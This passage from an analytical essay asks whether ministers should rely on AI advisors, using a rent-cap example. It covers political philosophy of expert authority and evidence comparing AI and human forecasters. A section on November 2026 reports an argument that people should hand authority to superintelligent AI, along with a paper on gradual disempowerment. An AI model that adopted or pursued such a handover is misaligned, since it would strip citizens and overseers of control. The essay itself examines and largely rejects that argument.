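Understanding matters more when a question is unlike any in the advisor's track record. People trust an experienced housing economist on a new kind of rent cap partly because they think she understands why earlier caps had the effects they did. If an AI system lacks that understanding, its past success is weaker evidence that it will be right about a new kind of question.

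Other writers think reliance on an AI system should depend on the people and procedures around it. Sparrow and colleagues (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a machine's assertions can justify a belief or an action only if someone accepts responsibility for them. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) argues that the same model can deserve more reliance in one setting than in another. In its medical example, a clinician is better off if the system preserves the sources of each claim, lets people contest it, and makes clear who is responsible at each step. Similarly, a minister who can trace a forecast back to named studies can check whether the advisor has already counted the department's evidence.

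### The CRAFT principles as working rules

Fourie and colleagues at Stellenbosch University in South Africa are among those who see a language model as an instrument. They compare it to a calculator, except that it returns a plausible continuation of a text rather than a correct number. The model picks each word or fragment by sampling from a set of probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers. A minister who gets ten forecasts by asking a model the same question ten times therefore shouldn't combine them as if they came from ten independent advisors.

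Their five principles (control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency) give officials a cautious routine for using such a tool.

| Principle | What officials should do | In the rent-cap decision |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Decide what the model is for, choose it deliberately and stay able to work without it | The department keeps economists who can forecast rental supply themselves |
| Rigour | Treat output as unverified until they have checked it against original sources and human expertise | An analyst reads the studies that the advisor cites |
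| Accountability | Name a person who answers for each decision the model contributed to | The minister or a named official answers for the decision |
| Fairness | Look for people and views that the model under-represents, and consult other sources about them | Officials talk to subtenants, who rarely appear in rental statistics |
| Transparency | Disclose the model's role, more fully when it affects substance than when it only improves wording | The published paper states that the 70% came from an AI system |

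Fourie and colleagues follow the last principle themselves. They disclose that they used a language model to help collect and synthesise sources, to critique parts of the text, to write the first draft of their summary table and to help with the final edit.

The principles work best for claims that somebody can look up. An analyst can find out in an hour whether a study exists and supports the advisor's summary. A 70% forecast about the next three years, however, has no original source. The analyst can check the data and reasoning behind it and ask an economist for a second opinion, but can't verify the number until the three years are over, long after the decision.

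The principles also don't specify how much weight a forecast deserves after it has passed these checks. If the economist says 30%, the minister still has two forecasts and no rule for choosing between them or combining them. With Lange's conditions, she would at least know to ask whether the economist is as reliable as the advisor, and whether the advisor had already seen the economist's evidence.

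Nearly all of the CRAFT safeguards protect against relying on a model too much. An official could follow every one of them and still reject a forecast that was better than her own.

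## The case that accuracy gives an advisor no right to decide

The first two views are about how the minister can reach the most accurate estimate. The third holds that even a perfect estimate would not settle who may decide for the city. If the advisor has a far better record on housing than the department, the minister has a strong reason to believe the advisor's forecasts, but tenants who lose the rent cap can still ask why its recommendation should bind them.

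### Being right and being in charge

The standard statement of this objection in political philosophy is Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2007). Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at identifying them. But he denies that their knowledge gives them authority, which he defines as the moral power to require others to act. His reply to the expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?", and he calls the inference from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy.

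A patient usually does well to follow a doctor's advice, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis. Writing for Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund considers whether expertise could be that basis. He objects that if knowing best gives people the right to rule, then Catholics may rule everyone else provided that Catholic doctrine is true. Substituting economists for Catholics doesn't improve the argument, and neither would substituting the AI model with the most accurate forecasts.

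Estlund holds that a justification for power must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, including many mistaken ones but not crazy or vicious ones. Claims to expertise tend to fail this test. Even if researchers have checked educated voters for every known bias, a reasonable person may suspect one that nobody has thought of yet. A tenant could similarly suspect that an AI advisor's training has biased it in favor of landlords. For Estlund, such reasonable doubt defeats a claim to authority, even if the doubt turns out to be wrong.

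Accuracy still matters in Estlund's theory. Deciding laws by coin toss would treat citizens equally, since none of them would have any influence, but nobody thinks a coin toss could justify enforcing a law. Estlund compares democracy to a jury trial. Even a mistaken verdict binds the jailer, partly because trials are much better than chance at identifying the guilty. But the procedure doesn't have to be the most accurate one available. By the same reasoning, a jailer with software that outperformed juries would have no right to free the prisoners it rated innocent.

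A minister's power to override an AI advisor protects the public only if she would notice when to use it. That power, and the voters' power to remove her, are good reasons to say the advisor isn't in charge when she follows it now and then, for reasons she can defend. They are weaker reasons when she follows all 200 of its recommendations in a year and couldn't have told a bad one from a good one, because the city then gets the policies it would have had if the advisor had held her office.

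Elections may remove part of the problem. Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that a well-functioning representative democracy already produces a kind of rule by the knowledgeable, and that the usual objections to such rule don't apply to it. If voters choose a minister who has openly promised to follow an advisor's housing forecasts, her reliance on the advisor has some democratic backing, which it would lack if she had hidden it from them.

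*Authority and Expertise* offers a different objection to expert rule. In a divided society, citizens either have no reason to adopt a policy of obeying experts or have reason to obey different ones, so no expert gains authority over everyone. This division could become easy to see if tenants' groups came to trust one company's chatbot and landlords' groups came to trust another's.

### Reasons that citizens can follow and contest

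In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher adapts Estlund's argument to computers. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part in making them. He argues that legitimate procedures must let people participate in public decisions and understand them. Because growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder, he argues, it threatens legitimacy even when the results are good and no machine has seized power.

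Danaher illustrates the problem with Amazon's warehouses, where software assigns each product to whatever shelf has space. The system reduces waste and workers know why it exists, but they can't find anything without its directions. Danaher fears that public decisions could reach the same state through a series of sensible steps. He doesn't think it is enough for citizens to know a system's general purpose. If software selects people for tax audits, he thinks citizens should be able to examine the factors it uses, not just learn that it is good at finding evaders.

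Danaher doubts that governments should simply reject algorithms, because they predict some things better than experts do and careful design might make them less biased than officials. But he also doubts that human review solves the problem. Reviewers can't challenge an output that nobody can interpret, and if only specialists can interpret it, power passes to them.

A chatbot has one advantage over a score, because it gives tenants a written argument to dispute, but deference removes much of that advantage. If the minister drops the rent cap because of the advisor's track record, a tenant could refute the whole published argument without addressing her actual reason. To keep the decision open to challenge, she would have to publish that record and say what would make her stop relying on it.

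*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies to Danaher that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. This version of the objection is easier to apply because a critic of the rent decision has to name the right at stake, such as a landlord's right to answer the evidence against him.

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) asks three questions about any power over others: what its holders use it for, how they use it, and what gives them the right to use it. Good results bear only on the first question. Lazar argues that even a wise and benign dictator should not stay in power, simply because he is a dictator.

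Lazar argues that power is legitimate only if a reasonably competent citizen can find out whether officials are using it properly. He imagines a town that chooses 100 litter constables at random, in secret, and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up litter that you didn't drop. The town did appoint him, but he can't prove it, so Lazar concludes that the town failed to give him authority.

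Lazar thinks officials owe explanations to the whole political community, not only to the people a decision affects. When a landlord gains from an improper decision, his fellow citizens have reason to complain even if he doesn't.

For Lazar, this duty means explaining which rules and evidence a system used, whether a small change in the input would have reversed the result, and who authorised its use. It doesn't require explaining the model's inner workings. His example of the harm is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent out thousands of demands for repayment of supposedly overpaid benefits. An explanation of its method revealed that it applied an income-averaging rule that it should not have used. The housing minister could meet much of this duty by publishing her question, the advisor's sources, and its answers to reworded versions of the question.

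Lazar also argues that a public is less self-governing when it can't understand its government's reasons. He compares such a public to a person who bases every decision on a horoscope and happens to do well. The comparison is unfair to an advisor with a good record, since the minister has grounds to expect success and the horoscope reader doesn't. But it still holds in one respect, because the minister could use that record to tell parliament why she trusts the advisor and still be unable to say why the policy is right.

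Critics of this emphasis on explanation point out that patients would choose a more effective treatment over one that doctors can explain. Lazar answers that medicine has controlled trials, doctors whom patients have reason to trust, and a shared goal between doctor and patient. Governments often lack comparable conditions. His reply implies that opacity is easier to tolerate where an advisor's accuracy can be tested, so an unexplained 70% forecast is easier to accept than an unexplained recommendation to drop the cap.

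### Citizens choose the aims and experts find the means

The philosopher Thomas Christiano has made the main attempt to give expertise a large role without giving experts the right to rule. In his proposed division of labour, quoted by a critic on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2017), citizens define the aims of society, and legislators devise and carry out the means. For example, citizens can judge whether tenants' security matters more than cheaper housing for newcomers, but they would need years of studying economics to judge which policy best achieves either.

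Separating aims from means suits an AI advisor well. The public would set the aims through elections, and the minister would ask the advisor which policies serve those aims. Deferring to it about means would be no more undemocratic than telling a taxi driver where to go and letting him choose the route.

Citizens remain in charge only if the experts pursue the citizens' aims, and most voters can't check whether they do. In a 2012 chapter, Christiano relied partly on people with overlapping knowledge to do this checking. Some politicians and officials understand enough economics to question economists, and some journalists and interest groups understand enough to question the politicians. People like these could also check an AI advisor, but this would fail if they all used the same model to do the questioning.

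A second difficulty is that elections rarely settle aims in enough detail. Suppose voters want to protect sitting tenants and also to keep homes available to rent. The advisor estimates that a rent cap would spare 50,000 households a steep increase but remove 5,000 homes from the city's rental market. The cap is worthwhile only if sparing one household counts for more than a tenth as much as keeping one rental home. No manifesto specifies how much each should count, so whoever picks the policy also makes that judgment. Whether an advisor can keep such judgments out of its advice is disputed, but under Christiano's scheme the minister should at least ask for the two estimates and decide the relative weight herself, in public.

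### Brennan's defence of rule by the knowledgeable

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that citizens have a right that anyone with political power over them be competent and use that power competently. He compares voters to jurors. It would be wrong to enforce a guilty verdict from a jury that ignored the evidence, and an election also imposes its result on people who can't opt out. Since many voters are badly informed, he concludes that universal suffrage violates this right.

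His remedy is a moderate epistocracy, a system in which only sufficiently competent citizens may vote. He agrees with Estlund that superior knowledge is not enough to justify power over others (quoted in Econlib, 2011). His own principle excludes the incompetent from power without entitling the competent to it.

Brennan accepts for the sake of argument that restricting the vote would fail Estlund's test of reasonable acceptability. Democracy and epistocracy would then both be unjust, in different ways. He holds that epistocracy is less unjust and would probably produce better results.

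*The Democratic Duty to Educate Oneself* accepts the right to a competent electorate but rejects exams for voters, because citizens could not reasonably agree on what political competence is. This objection is strong against a general test of fitness to vote, but weaker against a narrow measure, such as whose forecasts of housing supply have been most accurate.

Brennan's principle is more plausible for ministers than for voters, because one minister's mistake can change a whole city's rents. It suggests that a minister who ignored a proven forecast out of pride would violate citizens' right to be governed competently. Estlund could agree that she should use the forecast. But the principle gives no reason to let the advisor decide how to trade off households against homes, since no score shows who is competent to do that.

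### Deferring on moral questions

The minister might still want to ask the advisor what the exchange rate should be. Philosophers disagree about whether people should ever settle moral questions by deferring to someone else, even in private life.

In "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009), Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat. A reliable friend tells her that it is wrong, and Eleanor simply believes it. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know it is wrong, but thinks she lacks moral understanding, which is the ability to explain why it is wrong and to work out what follows in a slightly different case. Hills thinks understanding matters because a fully good action responds to the reasons that make it right. She does not object to moral advice if the listener thinks it through and reaches her own judgment.

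Suppose a minister in Eleanor's position accepts on the advisor's word that sitting tenants should come first. She then learns that some of them sublet their flats at a profit. Unless she understands why tenants' security matters, she can't tell whether these tenants deserve the same protection, and has to ask the advisor again.

David Enoch replies in "A Defense of Moral Deference" (2014) that this concern with one's own understanding may harm other people. He considers someone who must decide whether to support a war and has a friend whose judgment on such matters is more reliable. Ignoring the friend raises the risk of supporting an unjust war. We expect people to reduce other risks to third parties when they easily can, and Enoch sees no reason to treat the risk of acting wrongly differently. He grants that a person who defers misses something valuable, but thinks it self-indulgent to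 secure it by putting others at greater risk.

Enoch's argument is stronger when the person deciding is a minister, because nearly all the consequences fall on other people. It also depends on her knowing that the advisor's moral judgment is better than hers. With a friend, she might remember past disagreements in which she later came to agree with the friend. She could keep a similar record for an AI system, but she might also come to agree with an advisor that was persuasive without having better judgment.

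Even if a public decision-maker could identify a moral expert, Enoch's argument would show only how she could avoid wronging people, not that the public must live under values that neither it nor its representatives chose. Her best use of the advisor on moral questions is therefore the one Hills allows, which is to ask it for considerations she has missed and then adopt only a judgment she can defend in her own words.

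### What citizens accept

Public opinion on giving AI political power varies by country. In 2021, researchers at IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about giving some of their parliament's seats to an AI with access to their data. In Europe, 51% were in favour. Support was 66% in Spain and 75% in China, but 69% of respondents in Britain and 60% in the United States were opposed. Respondents were comparing an imaginary machine with politicians they already knew, so some of the support may have been a complaint about politicians.

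Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich came closer to testing AI as an advisor in a 2020 experiment with 572 people. They described European Union decisions made by politicians alone, by AI alone, or by the two together. Participants tended to see AI as illegitimate when it decided alone. They rated the joint arrangement about as highly as politicians alone for its process and results, but saw politicians alone as more open to citizens' participation. With roughly 190 people per arrangement, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference.

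People may also judge particular automated decisions more favorably than automated decision-making in general. Theo Araujo and colleagues surveyed 958 Dutch adults for a 2020 study and found widespread concern about the risks of automated decisions. When the same people considered specific decisions in health, justice and the media, they often rated AI as highly as human experts or higher.

In a study published in 2023, Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen tested how people reacted to an algorithm's part in a visa refusal and in a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining the decision raised trust more than opening the algorithm to inspection, although the effects differed between the two cases. This fits Lazar's view that citizens need reasons more than technical access, but a false explanation might raise trust just as much.

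None of these results shows whether AI-guided decisions are legitimate. Legitimacy gives people a reason to accept a decision even when they disagree with it, whereas a survey records only whether they accept it. People can accept a decision because they don't know how officials made it, or reject a fair one because they lost. A 51% majority would also fall far short of Estlund's test, since a single reasonable objection can be enough to fail it. A minister can still use surveys to find out when she will need to defend a use of AI that she considers proper.

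### The argument of November 2026

In late 2026, the leaders of AI companies argued publicly about a much larger transfer of power. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, 25 November), Mills (2026) cited people familiar with internal discussions at the AI company Anthropic. They said some employees had reached a consensus that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should, if it can do so safely.

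Mills describes an argument that refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI is demonstrably better than any person at preventing disasters or curing diseases. This argument adds the step Estlund rejects to the track-record argument. Supporters compare handing over control to giving up driving once autonomous cars are safer. But people can't opt out of laws the way they can decline to ride in an autonomous car.

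Mills linked the view to remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In a February interview, Amodei said that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei has often argued publicly for human control, and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

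Amodei replied the same day that it is "absurd to suggest" he wants people to surrender their free will, Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* for Newsweek. Amodei wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He compared the question to old arguments for autocracy, which he thinks fail even if an autocrat would decide more efficiently.

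He also said the report confused AI governing society with AI completing a task, such as designing a cancer drug. He opposes the first and has mixed views on the second. Axios stood by its reporting, and a spokesperson told Castro that the article "speaks for itself". The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks. His denial and the report about employees can both be true, since he was stating his own position and Mills's sources were describing what some of his staff believe.

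Rival executives had already spoken up for human control, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future", and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei also called handing government to AI a "terrible idea". A second Axios article, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), quotes his complaint that some rivals repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

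In an October lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had described the wider attitude as a "silent consensus" that AI will take over the direction of companies and governments. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people share this view because they think the takeover is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He said he despises the consensus, but conceded that he could be wrong about the future if autonomous AI companies begin to outcompete human ones.

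Amodei, Altman, Wang and Ball have all publicly opposed letting AI govern. But Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is hard to apply to a policy advisor. Forecasting the supply of rented homes is a task, and deciding whether to cap rents is part of governing. If a minister adopts every recommendation, that decision becomes another task for the AI, without any law or announcement.

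Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their institutions through many small steps, without any AI system seeking power. They expect that competition will push decision-makers to reduce human involvement, and that those who refuse will lose out to those who agree. A minister who insists on understanding each recommendation will decide more slowly than a colleague who signs them all, and if the advisor is good, her results may be no better.

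## Whether AI advisors are more accurate than officials and human experts

Accuracy matters on all three views, since even a minister who makes every decision herself needs good forecasts. On questions about the next few months, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. There is less evidence that AI systems can predict the effects of a policy, and forecasting results are weak evidence of how well they do open-ended analysis. The people in these comparisons are mostly skilled forecasters and academics rather than serving officials.

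### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

Superforecasters are people with exceptionally good records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had probably matched their accuracy.

ForecastBench tests how well AI systems estimate the probabilities of events that have not happened yet, so no model can have learned the answers in training. Half of the questions are dataset questions, which a program generates from series such as share prices or conflict data. The other half are market questions, which come from forecasting sites such as Metaculus and from prediction markets such as Polymarket, where people bet on events and the price works as a probability.

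The leading AI system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind ranged from 0.14 to 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, which the Forecasting Research Institute considers the better test of judgment because many of them concern one-off events.

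High p-values mean that the test found no clear difference, which is weaker than showing that there is none. The human sample is also small and old. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, counts 39 superforecasters who answered once, in July 2024. Only 57 of their market questions have known outcomes. The AI systems answered later questions, so the Institute adjusts the scores for difficulty, and it acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

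It is clearer that AI is catching up with human superforecasters than which of them is now more accurate. In January 2026, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reported that superforecasters were still ahead by 0.017 on the Brier score, or about one year of AI progress. The paper projected that AI would match them in November, but the announcement came four months earlier.

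### Live tournaments on Metaculus

Metaculus gives people and AI systems the same questions in the same week, which avoids comparing AI systems with an old human record. In its spring 2026 tournament, ten professional forecasters competed against a team of ten AI forecasting bots on 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Metaculus chose the bots based on their results on a separate set of questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes, so they may sometimes have had more recent news.

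For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score depends on the probability that each team gave to what actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The table's last column shows what each average would mean on a typical yes-or-no question where the professionals gave the right answer a 70% chance.

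| Tournament | Bots' average score | Bots' probability for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 70% |

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that professionals led bots by 1.25 points in the spring, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.247). The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported a smaller lead of 0.26 points in December (p = 0.935).

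Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in spring, and four of the ten did so in summer. Adding more bots to the team did not help. All 274 summer bots together trailed the professionals by 12 points, so a minister who averages the answers of every available chatbot may do much worse than one who picks a few with good records.

Bots have also done well against forecasters from the general public. De Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in a large open Metaculus tournament that was still running in August. A year earlier he had argued that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but he has changed his mind. He works with a company that builds forecasting bots.

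### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, disputes the claim that AI forecasts are as accurate. It has a financial interest in the answer, but readers can check much of what it says against public data.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters behind the 2024 human record worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research on the company's own forecasters found that teams beat individuals. But the benchmark does give the human side some help. As a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* pointed out, it compares one AI system with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member.

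The Metaculus results are a better reply, because those professionals forecast live and could talk to each other. Good Judgment itself cited Metaculus in July, saying that the professionals had won every round "by a large margin". In the spring results, which Metaculus published in September, that margin had almost disappeared.

Good Judgment also objects to ForecastBench's questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The company's clients ask about emerging risks and unfamiliar political situations for which there is little data. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that the questions with known answers so far are mostly short-range.

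This objection is harder to answer. The Metaculus questions cover a wide range of subjects, including elections and geopolitics, but their answers were also known within months. The housing minister's forecast covers three years, and no tournament of this kind has run long enough to show how accurate AI systems are over that period.

Forecasters with good general records can also be wrong about a field that is changing quickly. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in summer 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, but AI solved one in November.

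### Forecasts that follow the market

The company also objects that AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent market price for each market question, so a system could look skilled by repeating the price when the market is accurate. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

Dominus tested how much information the entries on ForecastBench add to market prices. Of 527 entries with enough data, 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the day their forecasts were due. None did significantly better after correction for the number of tests. That price was hard to beat because it was ten days newer than the one the forecasters saw. But three-quarters of the entries on the leaderboard would have done at least as well by copying the older price.

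Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. Cassi's Brier score was 0.022 better than the market's, and the superforecasters' was 0.017 better, each on their own set of questions. Both results are statistically significant if one looks only at those two forecasters, as people in the public dispute had done before Dominus ran the tests.

Like the AI systems, the superforecasters saw a price for every market question, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Copying the market price therefore can't explain why Cassi did as well as they did. But Cassi does rely on market prices. According to Bastani and colleagues, an earlier version compared its forecast with the price and had a language model review any large disagreement, which improved its Brier score by nearly 0.01.

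Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market, while superforecasters beat it. The test was a backtest, in which the system "forecast" past events while the testers tried to withhold later information. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that such tests are prone to leaks of that information. A leak would have helped the AI system, which makes its failure to beat the market more telling.

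Superforecasters beat a prediction market again in November. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.086 for the superforecasters on 16 races, against 0.101 for Polymarket, assuming the Democrat won in Alaska. This is weak evidence about AI, because the comparison included no AI system. The 16 races also provide less information than 16 independent events would, since the same national swing can decide several of them.

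An AI advisor that repeats a betting market's price is still useful to a minister who would not have looked it up. But she may mistake the advisor and the market for two independent sources. The advisor may also do worse on questions that have no betting market, such as the supply of rented homes in her capital.

On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, ForecastBench's own test models scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it. These models lacked the search tools that the leading systems use, so their scores understate how well a good forecasting system can do without a market price. The figures are more relevant to an official who asks a chatbot that can't search the web.

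### Predicting what a policy will do

The minister needs to know more than whether supply will fall. She needs to know whether her rent cap would make it fall.

A conditional forecast estimates how likely housing supply is to fall if a city caps rents. This can be misleading about the cap's effect, because cities tend to cap rents when homes are already scarce. Supply might fall after most caps even if the caps had no effect on it. A causal forecast would compare the same city with and without the cap.

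Alexander spoke to people at the Forecasting Research Institute about both kinds of forecast. About a year earlier, the Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. His interviewees thought the systems had improved but were still worse than top superforecasters, and they expected results from a new test within months. The Institute is also studying causal forecasts with Freeciv, a computer strategy game where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

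The best way to score causal forecasts in the real world is to compare them with the results of randomised trials. Researchers give a treatment to randomly chosen people and compare them with the rest, so a later difference between the groups is probably due to the treatment. Forecasters can predict that difference before the researchers publish it.

Language models predicted the results of experiments well even before the current generation. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 survey experiments with 469 measured effects and 119,330 American participants. They asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to answer as different kinds of Americans would, and used the differences in its answers between versions of each survey to predict the effects. Its predictions were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts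 of people, including for studies that appeared after its training data ended, but it systematically overestimated effect sizes.

Survey experiments measure what people say after reading a message or a question, which may differ from what they do when a law changes. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) uses studies closer to the decisions governments make, including trials of job-search support, school tutoring, tax appeals and HIV medication. She gave current models the researchers' published plans and asked them to predict the size of each effect. She used only results that came out after the models' training data ended.

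Vivalt measured errors in standard deviations, which express an effect relative to how much the outcome varies between people. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts about 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. On an exam with a standard deviation of 15 points, that would be 0.8 points.

The errors were small partly because most effects were small. Always predicting the average effect in the other papers would have given a median error of 0.082. The average squared error, which gives more weight to large misses, was 0.021 for Astra, 0.035 for this simple method and 0.040 for always predicting no effect. Astra clearly had skill, but both simple methods are fairly easy to beat.

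A department would normally begin by reviewing earlier studies of the same policy. Vivalt approximates this using a collection of older evaluations, predicting each study's result from the others on the same intervention and outcome. After she rescaled the older effects to match the size of the new ones, this method had an average squared error of 0.035, compared with 0.021 for Astra. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.116), and the two methods were tested on different studies.

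The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also fairly accurate. Vivalt asked for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained between 75% and 83% of the results. Errors tended to be larger when the ranges were wider, so a minister should treat a wide range from such a model as a sign of poor evidence.

The questions in Vivalt's sample are probably easier than those governments face. She started with 14,103 possible questions and could use only 1,459, mostly because the others had no matching result in the papers. The models also received detailed research plans, and they tended to do better when the plans were longer. A minister's idea for a new policy is often much vaguer than a research plan.

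The models may also predict some groups' behaviour less accurately than others'. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) reviews earlier research in which models could predict the results of economic field experiments but did less well on gender, ethnicity and social norms. The minister should therefore be more cautious about a forecast of how landlords will treat migrant tenants than about one of average rents.

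The largest difference is scale. Of the 39 papers Vivalt drew her questions from, 37 used some form of randomisation. The other two studied school phone bans and limits on buying sugary drinks with American food aid. A trial that protects 500 randomly chosen tenants from rent increases can show how those tenants fare, but it can't show whether landlords across the city will sell their properties. The minister's forecast depends mainly on how landlords respond, so a good record of predicting trial results is only indirect evidence for it.

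### How well people predict policy effects

Vivalt did not ask people to forecast the same trials, so her results can't show that the models are more accurate than experts or officials. Other studies suggest that experts and officials do not forecast very accurately.

In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed more than 53,000 human forecasts of research results. The average forecast was informative, but people tended to overestimate the effects. Academics were slightly more accurate than others, while expertise in the particular field made no difference. More confident people were less accurate, so a minister who picks the adviser who sounds surest may get worse forecasts.

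Forecasters overestimated how well novices would do in a trial of whether language models help with laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the median forecaster expected 12% of novices to complete the core tasks with only the internet and 27% with both the internet and a language model. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists were further off than superforecasters, with a median forecast of 30% for the internet-only group.

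In at least one such test, Ahrenshop, Golden and colleagues asked policy practitioners, academics and doctoral students to forecast the results of a field trial (*Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, 2023). The forecasts were poor.

These results make it likely that a good AI system would predict the outcome of a typical trial better than a typical official working alone. GPT-4 matched pooled human forecasts on survey experiments, and a pooled forecast is usually better than an individual one. But officials who run a programme know things that a research plan leaves out, such as which local offices are short of staff. None of these studies tested how much that knowledge improves officials' predictions.

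### Open-ended analysis

Much of what ministers ask for requires an advisor to identify the real problem, find the options worth considering and decide which evidence matters, as in a brief on rents. Unlike a probability or an effect size, this work can't be checked against an answer key, so researchers have to grade it by hand.

Good forecasting results are weak evidence that an AI system can advise on policy. As Good Judgment points out, ForecastBench doesn't measure skill at formulating the right questions. The Metaculus bots also received their questions ready-made. In Vivalt's study, AI models wrote the questions, but from plans in which researchers had already chosen the policy to test and the outcomes to measure.

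The minister's advisor could therefore estimate the effect of a rent cap accurately but never mention that a housing allowance might protect tenants with less harm to supply. A good forecasting record would be a reason to use its forecasts, but the minister would need other evidence before relying on it to choose which options to consider.

### What would settle the question

The most useful test of short-range forecasting would have superforecasters and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time, with the superforecasters working in teams and updating their forecasts, and no one seeing a market price. A small difference would still be hard to detect. Results in the spring Metaculus tournament varied so much between questions that measuring the gap to within 1.25 points would take about 800 questions, rather than 99.

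A minister doesn't need to wait for that answer, because a gap of 1.25 points would hardly ever change a decision. It matters more to her whether the AI system forecasts more accurately than her own department. She could find out by having both forecast the same few hundred outcomes the department cares about, such as monthly rents, building permits and project completion dates. If the officials did better only on questions where they had inside information, she would know when to listen to them instead.

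Researchers have yet to directly compare how well AI systems and people, including the officials who would run each programme, predict the results of the same policy trials. This should be easy to arrange, because the platform that DellaVigna and Vivalt studied already collects human forecasts before results are known. If AI proved clearly more accurate, that would justify relying on it to predict the effects of small programmes. For policies as broad as a rent cap, forecasters would have to record their predictions before a number of cities changed their rules, then wait several years while researchers compared those cities with similar ones. Only a few dozen cities may ever provide a fair test.

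No outcome could prove a broad recommendation such as "drop the rent cap" right. Experts could still compare the analysis behind such recommendations by grading briefs from AI systems and civil servants without knowing which were which. They would look for factual errors, missing options and misread evidence. If the AI briefs consistently scored higher, a minister would have good reason to start from the AI's analysis rather than her department's, but she would still have to decide for herself how much tenants' security matters.

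## Whether officials can tell good AI advice from bad

Even an accurate advisor makes mistakes, so the housing minister does best if she follows its good advice and overrides the bad. She can fail by rejecting advice that is better than her own judgment or by accepting advice despite signs that it is wrong. People have made both errors in experiments. Most of the evidence suggests that people catch some bad advice but reject so much good advice that their decisions are no better than a strong advisor's.

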